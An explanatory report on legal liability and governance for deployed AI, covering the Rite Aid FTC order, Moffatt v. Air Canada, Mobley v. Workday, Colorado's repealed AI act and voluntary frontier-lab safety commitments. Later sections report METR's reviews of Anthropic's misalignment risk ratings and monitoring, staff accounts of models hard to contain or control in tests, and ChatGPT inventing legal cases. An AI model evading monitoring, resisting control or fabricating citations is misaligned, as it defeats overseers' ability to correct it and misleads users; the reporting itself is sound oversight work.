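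The FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed at every stage. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid did not consider whether errors would affect some groups more than others, although about 60% of the stores with the system were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all its stores. It did not ask its first vendor for accuracy tests, and it signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot without measuring how often the system made false matches. When it switched vendors, it again obtained no evidence of accuracy.

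Rite Aid's policy was to give employees one to two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that they had received it. The training materials explained how to use the app, with little or nothing about false matches. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

Rite Aid also required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts. One photograph, which a store in the Bronx added in May 2020, had generated more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of the photograph's alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, always as "Bad Match". A monthly list of the photographs with the most alerts would have exposed the fault,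 but this one stayed active.

The FTC could bring this case without an AI statute because general federal law already prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Customers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about, and Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal it.

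### The order as a list of duties

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from using facial recognition in its shops and on its websites for five years. Within 45 days it had to delete the photographs and videos it had used, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. It could use other biometric security systems, such as voice analysis, only if it first set up a monitoring programme. Most of that programme would suit any deployer:

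| Duty | What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Rite Aid considered only bad publicity and customer acceptance | A written assessment before use and every year, covering harm from wrong outputs and differences between groups |
| Get information from the vendor | It never asked for accuracy tests | Contracts that oblige vendors to supply what the assessment needs |
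| Test | It did not measure false matches, even in the pilot | Tests before use and every year, in realistic conditions, with error rates by group |
| Control the input data | It used blurred and badly lit photographs | Written quality standards, and monthly removal of images linked to two or more wrong outputs |
| Train staff | Training hardly mentioned errors | Annual training on the system's limits and on automation bias |
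| Monitor | Employees left two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome | A record for each output of whether it was wrong and what staff did |
| Inform people and hear complaints | Employees had orders to keep the system secret | Notices, confirmation of each complaint within 7 days and an answer within 30 days after that |
| Stop | It kept using entries that repeatedly caused false matches | No use without sound scientific evidence of accuracy, or if a serious risk remains |

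The order also required Rite Aid to put a qualified employee in charge of the programme and to send its board the assessment at least once a year.

The rule on stopping goes further than Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers to suspend a system that appears to present a risk. Rite Aid also had to stop using its system if it lacked good evidence that the system worked, so it could not keep using it merely because nobody had looked for problems.

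Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, told industry that the Rite Aid order was a "baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Other companies can use it that way, but the order bound only Rite Aid and included no fine, and no court tested the allegations or the legal theory. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn from its experience how well such a programme works.

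### The FTC since 2025

The FTC has become much less likely to bring a case like this one. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in its AI Action Plan that July his administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) calls the result a "dual approach", in which the agency restricts AI products less but still pursues companies that lie about them.

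In December 2025, for example, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because users could produce fake ones. The FTC concluded that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool unlawful. The decision protects sellers of general tools, but it is no defence for a company that uses one carelessly.

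The FTC's recent targets include Workado, which allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of its software for detecting AI-written text, and Air AI, which accepted an $18 million judgment over claims about how much money its customers would make. All the recent cases DiResta describes concern what companies said about products they were selling, rather than harm a company caused by using a system it had failed to test. But the law on unfair practices has not changed, so a later FTC could return to the reasoning in the Rite Aid complaint.

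### A company answers for its chatbot

An injured person can also sue without waiting for a regulator. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

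In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, Canada, treated the claim against the airline as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

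Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but this did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

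Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce. An airline with records of regular tests and quick corrections would have had a better argument that it took reasonable care. Still, a company should expect to be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

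### When leaving out a precaution is negligent

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Reasonable care does not require a company to prevent every accident.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot advises customers on using power tools, and a dangerous answer could cause injuries costing $2 million. Without further checks, the chance of this happening in a year is 4%. An expert review of the chatbot's safety answers would cost $40,000 and cut the chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $80,000 to $20,000, a saving of $60,000, which is more than the review costs. If the retailer skipped the review and someone was hurt, it would find that decision hard to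 defend.

A second review at the same price might cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $10,000, less than the review costs, so the formula does not require it.

The calculation counts the whole loss, including the part that falls on victims who never sue.

Courts rarely have such exact figures. They usually consider what similar companies do, what the vendor advised in its instructions and whether earlier incidents gave a warning. In many American states, breaking a safety statute also counts as evidence of negligence or even proves it. A company that has tested its system can at least show why it thought a risk was small, rather than having to defend a guess after an accident has made the danger look obvious.

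Negligence claims work best for physical injuries. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship, such as the one between Air Canada and its customer. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool would therefore usually rely on discrimination law.

### Why care may be no defence to discrimination

A company can break discrimination law unintentionally, even if it was careful. Under US law, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group has a "disparate impact". If applicants show that a tool has this effect by race or sex, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicants can win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Age claims are easier to defend, because the employer needs to show only that it relied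 on a reasonable factor other than age.

None of these legal tests depends directly on how much effort the employer put into checking the tool. If the age gap in the retailer's tests comes from a penalty for old graduation dates that have nothing to do with the work, careful assessments will not justify it. German law also requires the criterion to be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and an applicant can claim compensation for the indignity without proving fault.

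Care helps an employer indirectly, because testing can reveal that an AI tool disadvantages a group before anyone loses a job over it, and can show whether the tool's criteria predict good work. California's civil rights rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. But an employer that finds an unjustified gap between groups and keeps using the tool creates evidence against itself.

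A regulator can treat a failure to test as part of the alleged wrongdoing, as one did in Massachusetts. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to decide on loans. One model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for unfair effects, adopt written controls and report to the attorney general.

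The college default rate may well have helped predict who would repay, but that does not by itself make it lawful for a lender to use, because another factor might predict repayment almost as well with a smaller effect on minority applicants. A lender can find out only by testing alternatives.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023, is the leading test of who is legally responsible for a hiring tool. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His complaint named Workday, the vendor, but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*).

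Federal discrimination law applies to employers and defines the term to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it merely sold software, but Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims continue in July 2024. Under her ruling, a company can be liable as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional function that the employer has handed over, such as rejecting applicants. The complaint alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

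Judge Lin illustrated the need for this rule with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who unknowingly used the tool would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she dismissed Mobley's own intentional discrimination claims because he had not shown that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

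In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday later argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, HR Dive reports. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

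The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the claims could continue even if an applicant lived outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Judge Lin also held that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability, because Workday is responsible for its own part in the hiring process. A rejected applicant in Denver might therefore have a claim under Californian law against the retailer's vendor, if that vendor runs its tool from California.

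The same ruling let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim. She has asthma and has survived cancer, HR Dive reports, and she alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of ill health. The retailer found a similar danger in its own tool, which marked people down for career gaps.

#### What the agency theory leaves open

These rulings decide only that a vendor can be a defendant and that the applicants have alleged enough to proceed, not that Workday's tools discriminate. It is also unclear how much a tool has to do before its vendor becomes an agent. Chang distinguishes vendors that take a substantive part in hiring decisions from those that only supply a tool. Software that removes applicants without a driving licence on an employer's instruction probably doesn't make its vendor an agent, while software that ranks everyone by its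 own criteria probably does. But many products do both, and customers can change the settings.

Under this theory, the employer can still be liable alongside the vendor. Judge Lin relied on the principle that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating" functions such as hiring. A disparate-impact claim does not require the employer to have known how the tool worked. Mobley chose to sue only Workday, but another applicant could sue the retailer alone.

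Employers can also be drawn into a lawsuit without being sued. The plaintiffs in the Workday case wanted the applicant data of Workday's customers, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge found that Workday did not control that data. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed outside companies for it, and some replied that Workday should supply it. A retailer's purchase contract should say who will keep such records and who will answer a court's request for them.

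In the same order, the magistrate judge let Workday keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and the company had not sent the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a published fact sheet did not oblige Workday to reveal the results. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to run their own tests under lawyers' direction.

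A retailer that follows that advice and keeps its tests confidential will struggle to use them as proof of its care, and the recruiters and managers who could correct the tool may never see the results. It makes sense to keep routine tests as ordinary business records and reserve confidentiality for legal advice on what the results mean. The ruling also gives buyers a reason to demand a vendor's test figures before signing, since a statement that the vendor tests for bias reveals very little.

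### Colorado's duty of care, repealed before it applied

Courts developed the general duty of reasonable care over centuries, but Colorado tried to legislate one specifically for AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". A deployer that ran a risk-management programme, completed impact assessments and gave the required notices would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption with other evidence.

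The act never took effect. It was due to apply from February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June. The AI developer xAI challenged it in federal court, where an order in April paused enforcement. In May the legislature repealed it and passed the present act.

Businesses had objected that the assessments were expensive and the duty was vague. A small company would have had to foresee discrimination by a system it could not inspect, and a court might later have decided that the company had not done enough to foresee it. The presumption partly addressed the vagueness by specifying what companies should do, but it also turned the duty into the paperwork they wanted to avoid.

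Privacy groups such as EPIC have long argued that companies should assess and test automated systems before using them on people. On that view, the repeal removed the most useful part of the law. Under the repealed law, Colorado's attorney general could have acted against a company that launched an untested hiring tool, even if no applicant had discovered the problem. Under the present act, the attorney general can punish a missing notice, but a company that sends accurate notices about a badly chosen tool may have complied. Discrimination law still applies, but usually only after the tool has rejected people.

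#### Federal pressure

The federal government had also turned against the 2024 act. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception pre-empts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers outputs towards another goal may be deceiving them. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the proposal mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. PPC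 Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) interprets the proposal as also targeting Colorado's revised act.

A policy statement alone cannot cancel a state law. A court would have to find that a company could not obey both the state and federal laws, or that the state law obstructed the federal one. That seems hard to show for a law that mainly requires notices and human review, because neither changes a tool's output. DiResta also explains that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing that its system pursues other goals.

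The proposal is based on the assumption that reducing bias makes a tool less truthful. This can happen, for instance if a company forces equal selection rates on groups whose qualifications for a job differ. But reducing bias would probably make the retailer's tool more truthful. If the tool underrates people who took time off to care for a child, removing that penalty makes its rankings fairer and more accurate.

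### Penalties and who ends up paying

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems or its transparency duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether the company acted negligently or on purpose, and what it did to limit the harm, so good records can reduce a fine.

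Colorado allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If the retailer sent the required notice to none of its 660 rejected applicants in the state, and each omission counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $13.2 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for a first mistake, but a system for sending notices would cost little by comparison.

Deployers often try to pass such costs to the vendor through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Colorado's current act voids certain indemnities, broadly those that would protect a company from the consequences of its own discrimination. The retailer could not rely on the vendor to pay for discrimination that the retailer caused, for example by choosing a cut-off that it knew excluded older people. Nor could the vendor shift responsibility for its own faults to the retailer, so both companies still have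 a reason to be careful.

Even where an indemnity is lawful, an applicant can still sue the retailer, which must then recover the money from a vendor that may be unable to pay. Many contracts instead put the risk on the deployer. Alerts from Rite Aid's first vendor stated that "the entire risk" of the information's quality lay with the user.

### How much enforcement has happened

The EU AI Act's duties for companies that use hiring tools start in December 2027, so no authority can yet fine a company for breaching them. Data protection authorities have acted under older law. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not ensured that the algorithms managing its riders were accurate and had not given riders a proper way to challenge decisions.

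In the United States, the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, reached a $365,000 settlement in 2023 with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case was easy because the software applied an explicit age limit. Disparate impact cases are harder because they depend on statistics, and in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of them. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency to reopen the investigation of her complaint. A federal court dismissed her suit in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge the agency's decision, as Maatman and colleagues report. The court suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

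Courts have been quickest to punish careless use of AI in their own proceedings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge could look up the cases and find that they did not exist, but a rejected applicant has no similar way to check an AI system's ranking.

So far, most enforcement has involved conspicuous faults, such as an explicit age limit or a system that mistook a Black woman for a blonde woman. A deployer whose tool ranks older people slightly lower is much less likely to be caught. If the retailer put the chance of a full $13.2 million penalty in Colorado at 1% a year, its expected cost would be $132,000 a year. At 0.1%, it would be $13,200, less than the retailer already spends on having recruiters review the tool's rejections.

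## What companies have promised voluntarily and what they have done

Regulators rarely punish careless use of AI, so a lot depends on what companies do voluntarily. Since 2023 many have made voluntary safety commitments. The best-known, from the laboratories that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, mainly concern severe risks such as biological weapons. These commitments have little to do with the retailer, although its ranking tool may run on one of those models. Ordinary deployers can, however, also sign the EU's AI Pact.

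### The main commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

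In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. On a strict reading, a company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 had no obligations under them. The September commitments covered any model stronger than the signatory's own best model.

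Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publishing a safety framework that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. The framework must include thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", a company that cannot keep a risk below its threshold will not develop or deploy the model at all.

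In September 2024, companies began signing the AI Pact, a set of pledges to prepare early for the EU AI Act. The core pledges, which every signatory makes, are to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. The pledges are not legally binding. According to the European Commission, more than 230 companies have signed, including IKEA, Booking.com and the ferry operator Brittany Ferries. Workday, the vendor in the *Mobley* case, has also signed.

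The newest of these documents is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Developers that signed it commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it contains no deadlines or shared risk limits.

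### Which promises anyone can check

The Seoul signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit". That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so any signatory that had not published a framework by then had broken its promise, and the public could check this. By the end of 2025, METR's public list of such frameworks covered twelve companies, so at least four signatories still had none that METR recognised.

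The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could halve its safety team and still claim to have kept this promise by arguing that the remaining staff had more influence. It would clearly break the promise only if it abolished the team, and perhaps not even then if it moved the work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test to score this clause. They looked for a named team and for documents showing that it had enough resources or the authority to act.

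Most promises fall somewhere between these two:

| Promise | What would break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities and limits (White House) | Releasing a covered model with no report | Anyone, though a thin report may still pass |
| Identify likely high-risk systems (AI Pact) | Having no such list by the date in the company's own timetable | Staff, and outsiders only if the company reports honestly |
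| Protect model weights (White House) | Leaving them open to theft | Staff or an inspector, or everyone after a theft |
| Be able to shut down a model in internal use (Paris) | Having no working shutdown mechanism | Staff or an inspector |
| Stop if risks stay above the threshold (Seoul) | Continuing after its own assessment put the risk too high | Mainly the company, which sets the threshold and does the assessment |
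| Support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Paris) | Refusing a test that was appropriate | Nobody with certainty, since the text does not say who decides |

The promise to stop is the most important in the table and among the hardest to enforce, even morally, because a company can avoid triggering it by choosing a high threshold or judging its safeguards sufficient.

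### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the commitments. They scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, based only on what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

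The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. Companies did much worse on promises that cost money or exposed them to scrutiny. The average score was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for weights, but the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government.

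A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm may have good reasons to keep its security measures quiet. Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them, such as protecting model weights at firms that mostly do not develop models. High scores can also mislead. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies got the points despite making no models that generate them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

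The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because some companies would have tested and reported on their models regardless. Its clearest finding is that the White House set up no way to monitor the promises. Researchers therefore had to judge compliance from blog posts and technical reports more than a year later.

Four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

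### What ordinary deployers did under the AI Pact

The AI Pact is a better guide to companies like the retailer. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* reports that 18% of the Pact's signatories only deploy AI and another 63% both deploy and provide it. All signatories "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core pledges, and more than half went beyond them, for instance by sharing training materials or adapting their data protection procedures to the AI Act.

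That is weak evidence of safer AI. A company can initiate a process by holding one meeting, and the Commission is reporting on a scheme it promotes. Only around 7% of the about 3,265 organisations in the wider AI Pact network made pledges, and those were probably the companies that were already best prepared.

The core pledges also add little to what the law requires. AI literacy became a legal duty in February 2025, less than five months after the first companies signed. If the retailer signed today, its inventory, staff training and division of responsibilities would probably satisfy all three pledges. Only the optional pledges, such as introducing human oversight before December 2027, would commit it to anything new. Starting early still has some value, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties and a company that had waited for the law would now be waiting longer.

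### Commitments that companies have weakened

Safety frameworks are the most detailed voluntary commitments, but companies can rewrite them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its competitors did. The third version dropped that unilateral commitment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this in a list of ways Anthropic had disappointed him, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", because it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

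Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered him at length. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic has accepted large commercial costs for safety, for example by delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions aggressively, and that it can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

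OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

The argument for flexibility is partly right. The first frameworks set thresholds for abilities that no model yet had, and a company that learns its test was poor should replace it. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. But dropping a promise to stop is different from improving a test. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop that makes no exception for what competitors do.

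### METR's checks on Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has let the evaluation group METR review parts of them. The August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its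 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model's lack of ability is a safeguard that disappears as models improve. If the low rating had rested on good monitoring instead, it might also have applied to the next model.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In September Amodei had made a more ambitious promise, to embed evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received such access in October, along with company hardware and office space.

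Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. METR, which had better access, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers cannot judge most of the underlying evidence for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative so that it would not help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

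Some critics think such checks are worse than none. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no powers that Anthropic could not withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can tell the public that a rating is poorly supported but cannot stop a release. The record gives less support to the charge that METR cannot be critical, since both of its autumn reviews contradicted Anthropic on points the company would have preferred to win.

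Anthropic has also reported things that outsiders would probably never have discovered. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that the company disclosed in its August report. More secretive competitors withhold this kind of information, so a simple count of known failures would penalize companies for being open.

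### Criticism from staff

Employees can see parts of a company that outsiders cannot check, and in autumn 2026 some raised concerns. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

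In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

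Accounts like these do not show how many employees agree, and people who resign are likely to be the most worried, but they do show where the written promises are weak. A promise about releases has no effect on a dangerous model that a laboratory uses internally and never releases. The Seoul text covers development as well as deployment, and the Paris Call expressly mentions internal use, but neither gives outsiders the right to inspect what laboratories do.

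### Whether voluntary commitments are worth having

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023, more than four years before the EU's duties for hiring tools are due to apply. Companies can also write more detailed rules than legislators, because they know their models, and they can correct a bad rule within weeks. Legislators can then see what works. Several laws now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies first did voluntarily.

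However, a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty unless some other law applies, and competition makes promises expensive to keep. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories have each promised to delay a model until they fix a fault. A laboratory that delays gains $100 million in avoided trouble if its rival delays too, but loses $400 million in business if the rival goes ahead. On financial grounds, it should delay only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. (At 80%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $80 million.) Trustworthy outside checks could raise that confidence, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down. A penalty for breaking the promise would work even between laboratories that distrust each other.

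Supporters of voluntary commitments often accept this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. The record since then supports him. Companies have mostly kept the promises that cost little to keep or were easy to check, and Anthropic withdrew one of its most demanding promises before that promise ever required it to stop.

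Companies also choose which risks their promises cover. The laboratories chose catastrophic ones, such as bioweapons and runaway AI research. These deserve attention, but a retailer cannot learn from such commitments whether a model marks down applicants who took five years off to raise children, so a vendor that advertises its model supplier's safety commitments has not answered the retailer's questions about hiring.

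## How a voluntary commitment becomes enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can face a penalty if a law covers what it said or did. Suppose an AI developer states on its website that it tests every model before release, and then releases one untested. No law required the statement, but regulators, investors, customers and injured people may be able to use it against the developer.

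### False claims

US consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and to affect their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive them. If a developer says that it tests every release, it is describing an existing practice, so one untested release makes the statement false. "We are committed to responsible testing" would carry less risk, because it is hard to say what would make it false.

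The FTC has used this law to enforce voluntary privacy promises since 1998, when it charged the website host GeoCities with misrepresenting what it did with its members' personal data. GeoCities settled. For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain only an order, but a company that violates the order risks fines. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

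Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a voluntary code and then breaks one of the code's commitments. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to influence what the average consumer buys. "We test every model before release" could meet these conditions if it were part of a code, but the AI Pact's pledge to promote AI literacy probably could not.

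Investors can sue a listed company, which Anthropic became in November 2026. They generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They do not have to prove the company's intent if the false statement was in the registration documents for a share offering. In a hypothetical case where investors bought 50 million shares while a false claim stood and the price fell by $4 a share when it was exposed, they could seek up to $200 million. Because damages can be this large, a listed developer may fear its shareholders more than the FTC.

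The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, can also act on its own. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay it a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. But courts often dismiss investors' suits that rest on vague statements such as "safety is our priority", and any compensation goes to shareholders, not to people the untested model harmed.

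### State laws on safety frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that make some of AI developers' own promises binding. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework.

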